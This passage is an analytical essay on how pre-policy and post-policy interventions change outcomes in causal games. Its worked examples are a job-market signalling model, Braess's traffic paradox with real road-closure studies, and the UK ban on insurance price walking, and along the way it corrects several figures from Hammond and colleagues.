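But in the leader-follower game, randomising can again preserve the value of commitment. Suppose looking costs the follower 0.05. In one equilibrium, the leader plays T 5% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays R without looking. The leader then gets the full payoff of 3. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that a mixed equilibrium also fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second mover can buy a more or less precise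 signal.

### Visibility as a matter of degree

Forcing B gives the leader a payoff of 3 if the intervention is pre-policy and 1 if it is post-policy. When her commitment is partly visible, her payoff in the examples above falls between these values, but not in proportion to how visible the commitment is. It depends on which equilibrium the players reach, and in one equilibrium it drops suddenly when the error rate passes 25%.

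Partial commitment can be worse for the leader than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can commit only to keeping their action within certain sets. If the sets are intervals that don't overlap, such as ranges of output for a firm, the leader's payoff lies between her payoffs with no commitment and with full commitment. With other collections of sets, she may get less than her lowest equilibrium payoff without commitment.

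Bagwell's leader also differs from one whose action has been fixed by an outsider. The follower dismisses Bagwell's signal because he thinks he knows what the leader wants to do, but her wishes are irrelevant if she has no choice. Suppose that in a fraction q of games an outsider forces the leader to play B, and that she is otherwise free and plays T. Before choosing, the follower hears a report of whether she has been forced, which is wrong 1% of the time. He should play R if the chance of B is above 1/3. After a report that she has been forced, the chance of B is

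0.99q / (0.99q + 0.01(1 − q))

which exceeds 1/3 once q is above about 0.5%.

If an outsider forces the leader in one game out of ten, the follower believes the report, and a forced leader averages 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, almost the pre-policy answer. If the outsider forces her in only one game out of a thousand, most reports that she has been forced are false alarms, so the follower ignores them and plays L. A forced leader then gets 1, exactly the post-policy answer, even though the follower hears an accurate report 99% of the time.

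We can represent this in a causal game by adding a chance variable for whether the outsider steps in and another for the report, with an arrow from the report to the follower's decision to show that he hears it. His policy is then the same in every round, and in the first case it includes playing R when he hears that the leader has been forced. Whether he should believe the report depends on the probability rules for these variables.

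## A university lottery in a job market

In the leader-follower game, the follower couldn't see the leader's action, so he had to rely on what he knew of her decision rule. In a job market, a firm can see whether an applicant has a degree. But what it can infer from the degree depends on why she went to university, and an intervention can change that reason without the firm knowing.

Hammond and colleagues take their main example from a model by the economist Michael Spence, in which a degree can be a useful signal even if it makes nobody better at the job. A worker is either hard-working or lazy. She knows which, and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system can detect whether she has a degree but not her temperament, and decides whether to offer her a job. In their worked answers, Hammond and colleagues assume that half of workers are hard-working.

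A job raises the worker's payoff by 5. University lowers it by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. The table lists the worker's payoff first.

| | Job offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, degree | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no degree | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
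| Lazy, degree | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no degree | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

### Who studies and who gets hired

Suppose the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability μ. Offering her a job gives it 3μ − 2(1 − μ) = 5μ − 2 on average, and rejecting her gives it −μ. An offer is at least as good as a rejection when

5μ − 2 ≥ −μ, or μ ≥ 1/3

A firm that knew nothing about an applicant would put μ at 1/2 and hire her.

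The worker compares the cost of university with the improvement in her chance of a job. Since a job is worth 5, a degree is worthwhile for a hard-working worker if it raises her chance by more than 20 percentage points, and for a lazy one if it raises it by more than 40. Hammond and colleagues list three families of equilibria, and we can check each against these thresholds.

In the first, nobody studies. Half of the applicants without degrees are hard-working, so the firm hires them all. Workers are sure to be hired without a degree, so they have no reason to get one. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates can be anything from "always reject" to "always hire". The worker's payoff is 5.

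In the second, the mixed equilibrium, lazy workers stay away from university and hard-working ones go half the time. A quarter of all workers then have degrees, and the firm hires them all because they are all hard-working. Among workers without degrees, one in three is hard-working, which is exactly the firm's threshold, so it is willing to randomise and hires 80% of them. A degree therefore raises the chance of a job by 20 percentage points, which leaves hard-working workers indifferent about going to university and is too little to attract lazy ones. Both types of worker get 4 on average.

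In the third, everybody goes to university. Graduates are now as likely to be hard-working as lazy, so the firm hires them all. Lazy workers will go only if a worker without a degree would have at most a 60% chance of a job, and the firm can use any hiring rule for workers without degrees that stays within this limit. The average worker gets 5 from the job and loses 1.5 by studying, which leaves 3.5.

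There are no other equilibria. If all the hard-working workers studied and no lazy ones did, the firm would hire only graduates, so a lazy worker would get 3 by studying and 0 by not studying. Lazy workers also can't study only some of the time in equilibrium. They would do so only if hard-working workers always studied. But then the firm would hire no one without a degree, since they would all be lazy, and would hire every graduate, since at least half would be hard-working. Every lazy worker would therefore want to study.

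The firm gets 0.5 in every equilibrium, the same as if it hired everyone regardless of their degrees. When everybody or nobody studies, the firm can't use degrees to distinguish between workers. In the mixed equilibrium it can, but it is indifferent between hiring and rejecting workers without a degree, so hiring everyone would give it the same payoff.

### A forced degree

Hammond and colleagues ask how well off the worker is if someone forces her to go to university without the firm knowing. This is a post-policy intervention, so the firm sees her degree and applies its old rule for graduates. If the firm hires graduates with probability q under that rule, her average payoff is 5q − 1.5, where 1.5 is the average loss from studying for a worker of unknown temperament.

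The paper gives the answer as −3/2 or 7/2. In the mixed equilibrium and the one where everybody studies, the firm always hires graduates, so q is 1 and the worker gets 7/2. In the equilibrium where nobody studies, q could be anything, because the firm has no graduates to apply the rule to. If it always rejects graduates, the worker gets −3/2. But the paper's description of this equilibrium also allows the firm to hire graduates with any other probability, so the full answer is every value from −3/2 to 7/2. The two printed values would be complete only if the firm had to treat all graduates alike.

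So the worker's payoff can depend on how the firm would treat somebody it has never met. The firm should reject an unexpected graduate only if it thinks her chance of being hard-working is at most 1/3, which means supposing that lazy workers are at least twice as likely as hard-working ones to end up at university by mistake. That seems backwards, because the mistake lowers a lazy worker's payoff more. If workers make a mistake less often when it lowers their payoff more, an unexpected graduate is more likely to be hard-working than lazy, and the firm should hire her. The post-policy answer would then be 3.5 in all three cases. But this requires an extra assumption about mistakes, which doesn't follow from best response alone.

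If the firm knows about the forced degree when choosing its rule, the answer is exactly 3.5. The firm expects every applicant to be a graduate with an even chance of being hard-working, so it hires them all. It is still indifferent between rules for workers without degrees, but no such workers will apply. Telling the firm in advance therefore changes the answer only if nobody was studying before and the firm's rule was to reject some graduates.

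Forcing a degree also differs from observing one. If we learn that a worker went to university, we can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody studies, and Hammond and colleagues give her expected payoff as 4 or 3.5. The 4 comes from the mixed equilibrium, where only hard-working workers study. A worker forced to study in that equilibrium may well be lazy, so her average payoff is 3.5, even though the firm treats her like any other graduate.

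### Places by lottery

The paper's pre-policy example is a lottery that sends each worker to university with probability 1/2, whatever her temperament. Winners must go and losers can't. The firm knows about the lottery before it chooses its rule. Graduates and non-graduates are then equally likely to be hard-working, so the firm hires everyone. The worker gets 5 for the job and pays half of the average cost of studying:

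5 − 1.5/2 = 4.25, or 17/4

A lottery and a forced degree are different changes, so the difference between this result and the −3/2 or 7/2 for the forced degree doesn't come only from what the firm knows. Even when the firm is informed in both cases, and so hires everyone, the lottery leaves the worker 0.75 better off because it sends half as many people to university. To isolate the effect of notice, we have to apply each change both with and without the firm knowing. Hammond and colleagues don't do this, but we can work out the missing figures from their payoffs.

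| Equilibrium before the change | Worker's payoff before | Forced degree, firm unaware | Forced degree, firm aware | Lottery, firm unaware | Lottery, firm aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Mixed | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everybody studies | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

Starting from the mixed equilibrium, the lottery lowers the worker's payoff from 4 to 3.75 if the firm doesn't know about it, and raises it to 4.25 if the firm does. (Each pre-policy answer here is a single number, so the problem of matching old equilibria to new ones doesn't arise.)

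These figures depend on the worker's chance of a job and the cost of studying. Before the lottery, the average worker has an 85% chance of a job and a study cost of 0.25. The lottery raises the share of graduates from a quarter to a half. Many of the new students are lazy and have a high cost of studying, so the average cost per worker rises to 0.75. If the firm keeps its old rule, hiring all graduates and 80% of everyone else, the chance of a job rises only to 90%. The extra 5 points are worth 0.25 to the worker, less than the 0.5 increase in study cost. If the firm knows about the lottery, the chance of a job rises to 100%, and the extra 15 points are worth 0.75, more than the increase in cost.

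Before the lottery, the firm had reason to be cautious about applicants without degrees. Hard-working workers went to university half the time and lazy ones never did, so applicants without degrees were disproportionately lazy. Under the lottery, a missing degree means only that the worker lost the draw. A firm that knows this has no reason to reject anyone, but one that doesn't will still reject a fifth of the applicants without degrees.

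The lottery affects hard-working and lazy workers differently. In the mixed equilibrium, both types get 4. If the firm is unaware, a hard-working worker still gets 4 whether she wins or loses, because she was indifferent about studying under the firm's old rule. A lazy worker gets 3 if she wins and 4 if she loses, so only lazy workers are worse off on average. If the firm is aware, every worker who loses the lottery gets 5. Hard-working workers then average 4.5 and lazy workers 4, so only hard-working workers gain on average.

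The firm also benefits from knowing about the lottery. If it doesn't know, it rejects a fifth of the losers, which lowers its average payoff from 0.5 to 0.4. If it learns of the lottery in time, its average payoff stays at 0.5. Knowing can't harm the firm here, because the lottery leaves the worker with no choice to make, so only the firm adapts.

The results from the other two equilibria are less mixed. If nobody was studying, the lottery harms workers whether or not the firm is aware of it, since it makes half of them pay for a degree they didn't need. If everybody was studying, the lottery again harms workers when the firm is unaware and helps them when it is aware. This time the unaware firm applies a rule for non-graduates that it has never had to use and that may reject all of them.

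The lottery removes the signal only because it forces winners to go to university. Suppose instead that winners may decline their place, and that the firm knows this. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody accepts a place and everyone gets 5. But there are also equilibria in which hard-working winners accept and lazy winners decline. A quarter of workers then have degrees, as in the old mixed equilibrium, and all of these graduates are hard-working. The firm again has reason to favour graduates, and it can hire anywhere between 60% and 80% of the rest. The average worker gets between 3.25 and 4, which is no better than before the lottery.

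### When the average worker isn't worth hiring

The compulsory lottery helps workers because a firm with no signal relies on what it knows about workers in general, and here the average worker is worth hiring. The conclusion changes if fewer than a third of workers are hard-working. Suppose only 30% are. Then there is an equilibrium in which all the hard-working workers and six out of seven lazy workers study. One graduate in three is hard-working, and the firm hires 40% of graduates and nobody else. Hard-working workers get an average payoff of 1 and lazy workers get 0, so the overall average is 0.3.

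A lottery gives half of all workers a degree. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, each graduate has a 40% chance of a job, and the average payoff falls to 0.15. If the firm does know, it infers that a graduate has only a 30% chance of being hard-working and hires nobody. The average payoff is then −0.85, because workers study but get no jobs. Workers now do better if the firm doesn't know, even though the lottery and the firm's reasoning are the same.

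A market with more varied applicants need not go to either extreme. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of generative AI and labour market signalling, compares estimated equilibria with and without access to signals. Without signals, the probability that a job post leads to a hire falls only from 40.86% to 40.23%, but employers hire fewer high-ability workers and more low-ability ones. The average winning bid also falls by about 5%, because employers give more weight to price. In the university game, the firm has a place for every applicant and no prices to compare, so losing the signal can only change how many workers it hires. An employer choosing one applicant from several will usually still hire someone, but losing the signal changes whom it picks.

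### Making every worker hard-working

An intervention can also change the workers. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* uses the same game to study an intervention that makes every worker hard-working. This affects a chance variable, so both the workers and the firm can adapt to it.

In the mixed equilibrium, the average chance of a job is 85%. Hard-working workers, half of whom have degrees, have a 90% chance, and lazy workers, who have no degrees, have an 80% chance. If every worker is made hard-working after everyone has chosen a policy, half of all workers study and the chance of a job rises to 90%. If everyone knows about the change before choosing a policy, the firm has no reason to reject any applicant it expects to meet, and the chance rises to 100%. So 5 percentage points of the rise come from the change in the workers' temperament, and the other 10 come from letting people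 adapt to it.

The paper's figure of 9/10 is right for a hard-working worker in the mixed equilibrium, both before the change and after an unannounced one, but the average chance before the change is 0.85. The paper also appears to have swapped the labels for going and not going to university in its results for the changed game. It assigns a payoff of 5 to workers who always go, but that payoff belongs to workers who don't go. Going lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1, so she can get at most 4.

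With the labels corrected, an announced change leads to one of two outcomes. Either nobody studies and each worker gets 5, or everybody studies and each gets 4. The second outcome requires that the firm would reject at least a fifth of any applicants without degrees, which is a best response only because there are no such applicants. A firm that planned sensibly for every kind of applicant would hire those without degrees, since it knows that they too would be hard-working, and only the first outcome would remain.

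An unannounced change improves workers' chance of a job but leaves their average payoff at 4. The extra 5 percentage points are worth 0.25, but the average cost of studying rises by the same amount because twice as many workers now go to university.

The case where every worker is hard-working is special, as we can see by raising the share of hard-working workers to 90% instead. If the rise is unannounced, the average worker has an 89% chance of a job. If it is announced, there are still two equilibria in which everyone gets a job, one where nobody studies and one where everybody does. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the average worker's chance is 97%. In the mixed equilibrium, the firm still hires all graduates and 80% of the rest, because a gap of 20 percentage points between these hiring rates still makes a hard-working worker indifferent about studying.

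The workers are the ones who adapt. Hard-working workers now study about 94% of the time instead of 50%, which brings the share of hard workers among those without degrees back down to a third. The share of workers with degrees rises from 25% to 85%. The workers' average payoff stays at 4, while the firm's rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

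## Closing a road

When the share of hard workers rose in the job market, adapting to the change left workers no worse off on average, but in a road network adapting can make everybody worse off. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can lengthen every driver's journey, even though nobody has to use it. Closing such a road shortens every journey again if drivers can change their routes.

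The usual textbook example comes from *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012). Each morning, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination through either junction A or junction B. The road from the start to A takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and the road from A to the destination always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order.

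If 2,000 drivers take each route, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, because the other route would then be slightly busier and slower.

Now suppose the city builds a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The road from the start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with every car on it, so drivers always reach B sooner through A than by the 45-minute road. For the same reason, a driver at A always reaches the destination sooner through B. The shortcut route is therefore the quickest whatever other drivers do. Everyone takes it, and the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

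If the city later closes the shortcut without warning, all 4,000 drivers discover the closure when they reach A after 40 minutes. Assuming they continue along the 45-minute road, their trip takes 85 minutes, 5 more than before the closure. If the city announces the closure, the drivers go back to splitting evenly between the two routes, and the trip takes 65 minutes, 15 less than before the closure.

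| Change | Trip before | Trip after, drivers unaware | Trip after, drivers aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut closes | 80 | 85 | 65 |
| Shortcut opens | 65 | 65 | 80 |

### How adapting can harm everyone

Every driver's trip takes 15 minutes longer because they all learn that the shortcut has opened, whereas a single optimising agent can't do worse by learning of a change in time to adapt. If one driver takes the shortcut while everyone else keeps to the old routes, that driver's trip takes 40.01 minutes, almost 25 minutes less than before. But the extra car on the road from B delays each of the 2,000 drivers already there by 0.01 minutes, or 20 minutes in total.

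As more drivers follow, each saves less time and delays the others more. The last one to switch saves 5 minutes but adds about 40 minutes in total to the other 3,999 drivers' trips. Drivers have no reason to consider that delay when they choose a route, so they all end up on the shortcut.

The shortcut would help little even if drivers cooperated. The lowest possible average travel time is 64.7 minutes, which requires 500 drivers to take the shortcut and 1,750 to take each of the other routes.

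### The network as a causal game

Braess's paper doesn't use causal games, so this mapping is our own. Each driver has a decision variable for the route and a utility variable equal to minus the travel time. A chance variable represents whether the shortcut is open, which has probability 1 in the original game. This variable and all 4,000 decisions have arrows into every driver's utility, since any car can slow down any other. The decisions have no incoming arrows, because the drivers choose their routes before they see anything.

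The unannounced closure is a post-policy intervention that sets the chance variable to "shut". The announced closure is a pre-policy intervention that changes the variable's mechanism from "always open" to "always shut". That mechanism has an arrow into every driver's decision rule, and the decision rules all have arrows into one another, so we have to work out all the routes again.

The payoff tables stay the same in both cases. They must already give a travel time for a driver who chooses the shortcut and finds it shut, and the assumption about stranded drivers determines that time.

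### What stranded drivers do

Suppose stranded drivers instead turn round, take 10 minutes to get back to the start and then go through B. Their trip takes 40 + 10 + 45 + 40 = 135 minutes. The post-policy answer has risen by 50 minutes, while the pre-policy answer is still 65 minutes.

Turning round is a bad plan, but best response alone doesn't rule it out, even if we give each driver a second decision at A with an arrow into it from the state of the shortcut. The shortcut is never shut in the original game, so a bad plan for that case does no harm, just as a bad rule for graduates does the firm no harm when nobody studies. To get 85 minutes, we have to assume that drivers respond sensibly to a closure they didn't expect.

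A different assumption can change both answers. Suppose a side street runs from A to B that never gets congested but is slower than the shortcut. If the closure is a surprise, assume that the drivers at A split between the side street and the 45-minute road until neither choice is quicker, or that they all take the side street if it is still quicker when everyone uses it.

| Minutes on the side street | Trip if nobody knows | Trip if everybody knows |
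|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83 | 83 |
| 10 | 85 | 80 |
| 15 | 85 | 75 |
| 25 or more | 85 | 65 |

If the side street takes 3 minutes, driving through A and then B is still the quickest route whatever the others do, so the closure adds 3 minutes whether or not the city announces it. If the side street takes 15 minutes and the city announces the closure, 2,000 drivers use the side street, 1,000 take each of the original routes, and everyone's trip takes 75 minutes. An announced closure improves on the original 80 minutes only if the side street takes more than 10 minutes. To get the full benefit, the city has to close the shortcut and leave no reasonable substitute for it.

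### How much traffic there is

The effect also depends on the amount of traffic, as Braess's original example shows. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), an English translation of the 1968 paper, describes a network of the same shape in which every road slows down as it fills. With x units of traffic, the two easily congested roads take 10x, the two longer ones take 50 + x, and the link between the junctions takes 10 + x. Braess works out the equilibrium with the link open for three levels of traffic. We can use his formulas to work out the effect of both kinds of closure, again assuming stranded drivers carry on from A.

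| Units of traffic | Link open | Link closed, drivers unaware | Link closed, drivers aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 72 | 61 |
| 6 | 92 | 94 for four units, 72 for two | 83 |
| 20 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

In light traffic the link is useful, so closing it lengthens the trip whether or not drivers know in advance. In heavy traffic nobody uses the link, because the roads on either side of it are too slow, so closing it has no effect.

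With 6 units of traffic, the announced closure shortens everyone's trip from 92 to 83. The unannounced closure starts from the old equilibrium, where two units use the link, two go straight on from A and two go through B. When the link closes, the two units that were using it also go straight on from A, and the trip for all four rises to 94. The two units going through B no longer share the last road with traffic from the link, so their trip drops to 72. The average trip falls from 92 to 86.7.

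So an unannounced closure can reduce the average travel time even though it delays most drivers. It couldn't in the 4,000-driver example, because everyone was using the shortcut and nobody was on the other routes to benefit. The drivers going through B in Braess's network would also prefer the closure to stay secret, since their trip takes 72 if it's secret and 83 if it's announced.

### Simulated closures in three cities

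The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the lowest possible total. In the 4,000-driver network with the shortcut, it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Closing a road can't reduce the lowest possible total, because a planner who could assign routes could have left that road empty. For a fixed amount of traffic, an announced closure can therefore reduce total travel time at equilibrium only if the ratio is above 1.

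In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) estimated the ratio for the main roads of Boston, London and New York. They took the layout, distances and number of lanes from Google Maps and used a standard engineering formula for how traffic slows travel on each road. For trips between one chosen start and destination in each city, the ratio reached about 1.30 in Boston, 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York.

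They then removed one road segment at a time and calculated the new equilibrium. In most cases travel times rose or stayed the same, but removing any one of 6 segments out of 246 in Boston reduced them. The same was true of 7 out of 217 in London and 12 out of 319 in New York.

These results show that the paradox can occur without a specially designed network, but not how common it is in real traffic. All the cars in each simulation make the same trip, and Youn and colleagues point out that different roads could be harmful for other trips. For Boston, they chose the traffic level with the highest price of anarchy, where there is most room for improvement. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) notes that in all three cities the price of anarchy is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates at intermediate levels and returns to 1 in heavy traffic.

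*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites a study of Singapore whose upper estimate for the ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22. Even at 1.22, no set of closures could cut total travel time by more than 18%.

Youn and colleagues recalculated the drivers' routes after every closure, so all their results are for pre-policy interventions. They didn't estimate what would happen to drivers who set out on their usual routes and found a street closed.

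### Real closures

To compare the two answers in a real city, we would need travel times for drivers caught by a surprise closure and for the same trips once traffic had settled. Travel times on the days in between may match neither answer, because drivers who know a road is shut still don't know which way everyone else will go. If all 4,000 drivers in the example heard about the closure and decided to go through B, their trip would take 45 + 40 = 85 minutes, the same as if nobody had told them.

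*Network Impacts of a Road Capacity Reduction* (Watling, Milne and Clark, 2012) came fairly close to observing this period. In July 2001, repairs to a collapsed sewer partly closed Fishergate, a street on the inner ring road in York, England. The researchers recorded partial number plates at points around the city during the morning peak, and compared five days before the closure with six days during it. On the route most affected, the average travel time rose from 7.57 to 10.28 minutes. The share of passing drivers who took that route fell from 22.8% to 20.4%, while the share taking one alternative rose from 21.2% to 24.6%.

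The share on the affected route was stable from the first day of the works, which Watling and colleagues suggest may reflect good advance warning. On another route, the first day differed from the later ones, so some drivers may have needed a day to learn. The York closure therefore seems to have been mostly pre-policy, but it still lengthened trips on the affected route. The study can't show what happened when the street reopened, because the works ran into the school holidays, when traffic is much lighter.

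A surprise closure is hard to study this way. The researchers had to know about the works in advance to survey traffic beforehand, and drivers could find out too. Even a planned closure can go wrong as an experiment. The same team had tried to study the closure of York's Lendal Bridge in September 2000, but it began on the same day as national fuel protests, and record floods followed. The team got only one usable day of data from the closure.

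The collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis in 2007 gave drivers no warning. Watling and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and others that compared traffic flows at 24 places from week to week. The collapse seemed to cause a temporary disturbance, but from six weeks on, the pattern of flows was not significantly different from the year before. This gives a rough idea of how long drivers took to settle into new routes. But weekly figures can't isolate the drivers who were already on their way when the bridge fell, and most others had presumably heard the news by the next morning.

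People often cite New York's closure of Broadway through Times Square as a real case of Braess's paradox. SSTI's *New study finds that road closures can alleviate congestion* (2019) reports that congestion in the area fell. But this could also happen if drivers moved to streets further away or stopped making the trip, so a local improvement doesn't establish the paradox.

*Displacing Congestion* (Bou Sleiman, 2024) looked for effects further away after Paris permanently closed 3.3 km of an eastbound expressway along the Seine in September 2016. About 40,000 vehicles had used this stretch each day. Bou Sleiman used hourly data from road sensors to compare eastbound roads that drivers could use instead with similar westbound roads, before and after the closure. The closure reduced average daytime speeds by 16.5% on the southern ring road and 17.5% on nearby city streets. The extra traffic on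 these roads was still there in the third year, and she found no significant shift to public transport.

These estimates describe the settled pattern. The city had announced the closure in December 2015, and the road had already been shut since mid-July for a summer event. Bou Sleiman also measures the effects year by year and leaves out August, so her figures can't show what happened in the first few days.

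Drivers in Paris had plenty of time to adapt, but the closure still slowed traffic on the roads they moved to. In the 4,000-driver example, closing the shortcut moves drivers from congested roads to roads where traffic never slows down. In Paris, traffic on the closed section had been flowing freely, and some of it moved to a ring road that was already congested.

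## A ban on charging renewing insurance customers more

A regulation can take an option away from firms. Hammond and colleagues apply causal games to UK home insurance, where the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wanted to stop insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. The FCA has since introduced such a rule and measured its effects, so we can compare the model with what happened.

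Insurers had been attracting customers with a low first-year price and raising it at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. Some customers stayed and paid more every year, while others spent time switching or haggling. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) reports that 6 million home and motor policyholders were paying high prices in 2018, and would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average price for their risk.

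### The model

Two firms sell the same policy, and each customer already has a contract with one of them. Both firms know which firm that is when they quote prices. The customer sees both quotes and then renews, switches or goes without insurance. A policy costs a firm £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer.

Savvy customers, 72% of the total, will switch firms if it saves them more than £38, the value of the time and trouble involved. The rest are inert and never switch. The firms can't tell which customers are savvy. Hammond and colleagues base these figures on UK data from 2013 to 2018, and assume that firm 1 has 60% of the customers and firm 2 has 40%.

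Before the ban, each firm quotes £206 to the other's customers and £244 to its own. The £38 difference is the most a firm can add to the renewal price without giving savvy customers a reason to leave. Charging £296 and keeping only the inert customers would earn it 0.28 × 90 = £25.20 per existing customer, rather than £38.

The ban is a pre-policy intervention, because firms know about it before they set their pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues model it by restricting the firms' rationality relations (the lists of decision rules they might choose) to rules under which a firm quotes every customer the same price. In the graph, this removes the arrows from the customer's current firm to the two prices. Each firm can still choose what that price is.

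According to the paper, firm 1 charges £288 and firm 2 charges £250 after the ban. Hammond and colleagues use these prices to test three hypotheses from the FCA, the second of which has two parts.

| FCA's hypothesis | Before the ban | After the ban | Paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer customers switch | 36% | 21.6% | Confirmed |
| Switching customers pay more | £206 | £250 | Confirmed |
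| Renewing customers pay less | £244 | £250 or £288 | Rejected |
| Customers are better off on average | £52 | £23.12 | Rejected |

The last row is the value of the policy minus what the customer pays, including any switching cost. The second figure should be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = £23.20. Each switching rate is an average over the possible outcomes, which Hammond and colleagues treat as equally likely. At the old prices, savvy customers at both firms are indifferent about switching, so the rate could be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%. At the new prices, only firm 1's savvy customers are indifferent, so it could be 0% or 43.2%.

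### If the firms couldn't adapt

Hammond and colleagues don't work out a post-policy version of the ban, but we can construct one. Suppose the ban takes effect without warning, after the firms have set their prices, and each firm has to charge everyone the average of its two old prices, weighted by the number of customers it was quoting each price.

Firm 1: 0.6 × 244 + 0.4 × 206 = £228.80

Firm 2: 0.4 × 244 + 0.6 × 206 = £221.20

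The gap between the firms is only £7.60, so nobody switches. The average customer pays £225.76, which is £18.24 less than before.

We assume that a firm caught by surprise would average its two old prices, since the ban doesn't determine what it would charge. But any single price between those two would leave customers at least as well off as before. They would save £38 if both firms charged £206, and nothing if both charged £244.

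These prices wouldn't last once the firms could change them. With firm 2 at £221.20, firm 1 could charge £259 without losing any customers. Before the ban, firm 2 could offer firm 1's customers £206 while still charging its own £244. Under the ban, firm 2 can't undercut firm 1 without giving its own customers the same discount, so undercutting is less attractive and firm 1 has less reason to keep its price down.

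### A test of the new prices

We can test whether £288 and £250 are equilibrium prices by working out what a £1 price cut would do. At these prices, firm 1's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and switching, because switching would also cost them £250 + £38 = £288. Profits in the table are per customer in the whole market.

| Firm 1's savvy customers | Firm that cuts its price | Its profit before the cut | Its profit after the cut |
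|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Firm 2, to £249 | 0.4 × 44 = £17.60 | 0.832 × 43 = £35.78 |
| Leave | Firm 1, to £287 | 0.168 × 82 = £13.78 | 0.6 × 81 = £48.60 |

One firm gains whatever the indifferent customers do, so these prices aren't an equilibrium.

No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium either. If nobody is switching, the cheaper firm can raise its price by £1 and keep its customers. If savvy customers are switching, the more expensive firm can keep them by cutting its price to within £38 of the other's. In the only remaining case, both firms charge the most that customers will pay, and firm 2 gains by cutting its price enough to attract firm 1's savvy customers. Hammond and colleagues assume that the firms don't randomise, so the set of answers is empty.

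If the firms can randomise, there is an equilibrium, and we can find a lower limit for its prices without solving for it. A firm can always charge its inert customers £295, so it will never set a price so low that it would make less profit than this even after winning every savvy customer. This gives each firm a minimum price. Each firm can then safely charge £37 more than the other's minimum, which guarantees it a higher profit and so raises its own minimum.

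Repeating the argument raises the minimums to £261 for firm 1 and £249 for firm 2, where they stop. At that point firm 2 can charge £295 without losing any customers, for a profit of 0.4 × £89 = £35.60. At £248 it would earn less, even with 83.2% of the market, the most it could get.

In this model, every customer pays more after the ban than the old renewal price of £244, and the average customer is at least £12 worse off. The paper's conclusions about prices and customer welfare therefore hold, even though the post-ban prices it gives are wrong.

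The conclusion that the ban reduces switching doesn't hold. If savvy customers were switching at the old prices, their current firm would earn only 0.28 × 38 = £10.64 per existing customer, and could earn £37 by cutting its renewal price to £243. Nobody switches in the only outcome that passes the test, so the ban can't reduce switching.

Hammond and colleagues consider a second intervention, which imposes the ban and cuts switching costs to zero. They find that both firms charge £224 and that customers are £20 better off than before the ban. These prices fail the same test, because at least one firm would gain by charging £223 and taking all the savvy customers.

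This time we can solve for the equilibrium in which the firms randomise, if we ignore rounding to whole pounds. Firm 1 earns 0.168 × 90 = £15.12, the same as if it charged £296 and sold only to its inert customers. The lowest price at which it could earn that much is about £223. Firm 2 earns £14.17, the same as if it charged that lowest price and won every savvy customer. The average customer therefore pays 206 + 15.12 + 14.17, or about £235.

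| | Average cost to a customer, including switching |
|---|---|
| Before the ban | £244 |
| Ban, firms can't adapt | £226 |
| Ban, firms adapt | At least £256 |
| Ban and free switching, firms adapt | £235 |

The second intervention therefore still helps customers, but by about £9 on average instead of £20. Savvy customers gain about £12 and inert ones about £1.

### The real rule and its forecast

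The FCA proposed its ban in September 2020 and published the final rules in May 2021. From 1 January 2022, firms could not charge a customer more to renew a home or motor policy than they would charge the same person as a new customer. Firms had seven months' notice of the final rules, and had until 17 January to get their systems ready if they compensated anyone overcharged in the meantime.

Unlike the rule in the model, the real rule allows firms to charge renewing customers less than new ones. On the same day, the FCA made it easier for customers to stop a policy from renewing automatically, so the package is closer to the paper's second intervention than to the ban alone.

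The FCA forecast that the pricing rule would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, £2.5 billion of it on motor insurance. It based this on two assumed scenarios, in which firms kept either 100% or 80% of their profit on new policies, rather than on a theory of how firms would set their new prices. When critics asked for a fuller analysis of competition, the FCA replied that it wasn't practicable to assess the new equilibrium in full.

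One respondent to the consultation argued that "strategic interaction" could reduce the pressure on firms to keep prices low, and so raise the average price. The model gives one way this could happen. The FCA accepted that less switching might lead to higher prices, but expected enough customers to keep shopping around to prevent it. A consultants' report put the benefit at £1.4 billion in the scenario where firms kept all their profit.

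Much of the forecast saving came from people who already had a policy when the rule took effect. Their renewal prices would fall, and they wouldn't have to pay the higher prices for new customers. Many had joined years earlier, when firms could offer a cheap first year and expect to raise the price later. The rule was effectively a post-policy intervention for those offers, because the firms could no longer change them. The model can't represent this, since its customers buy insurance only once.

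### What happened to prices

In July 2025, the FCA's economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues published *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. It used records from the start of 2019 to March 2024 for about 10% of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers.

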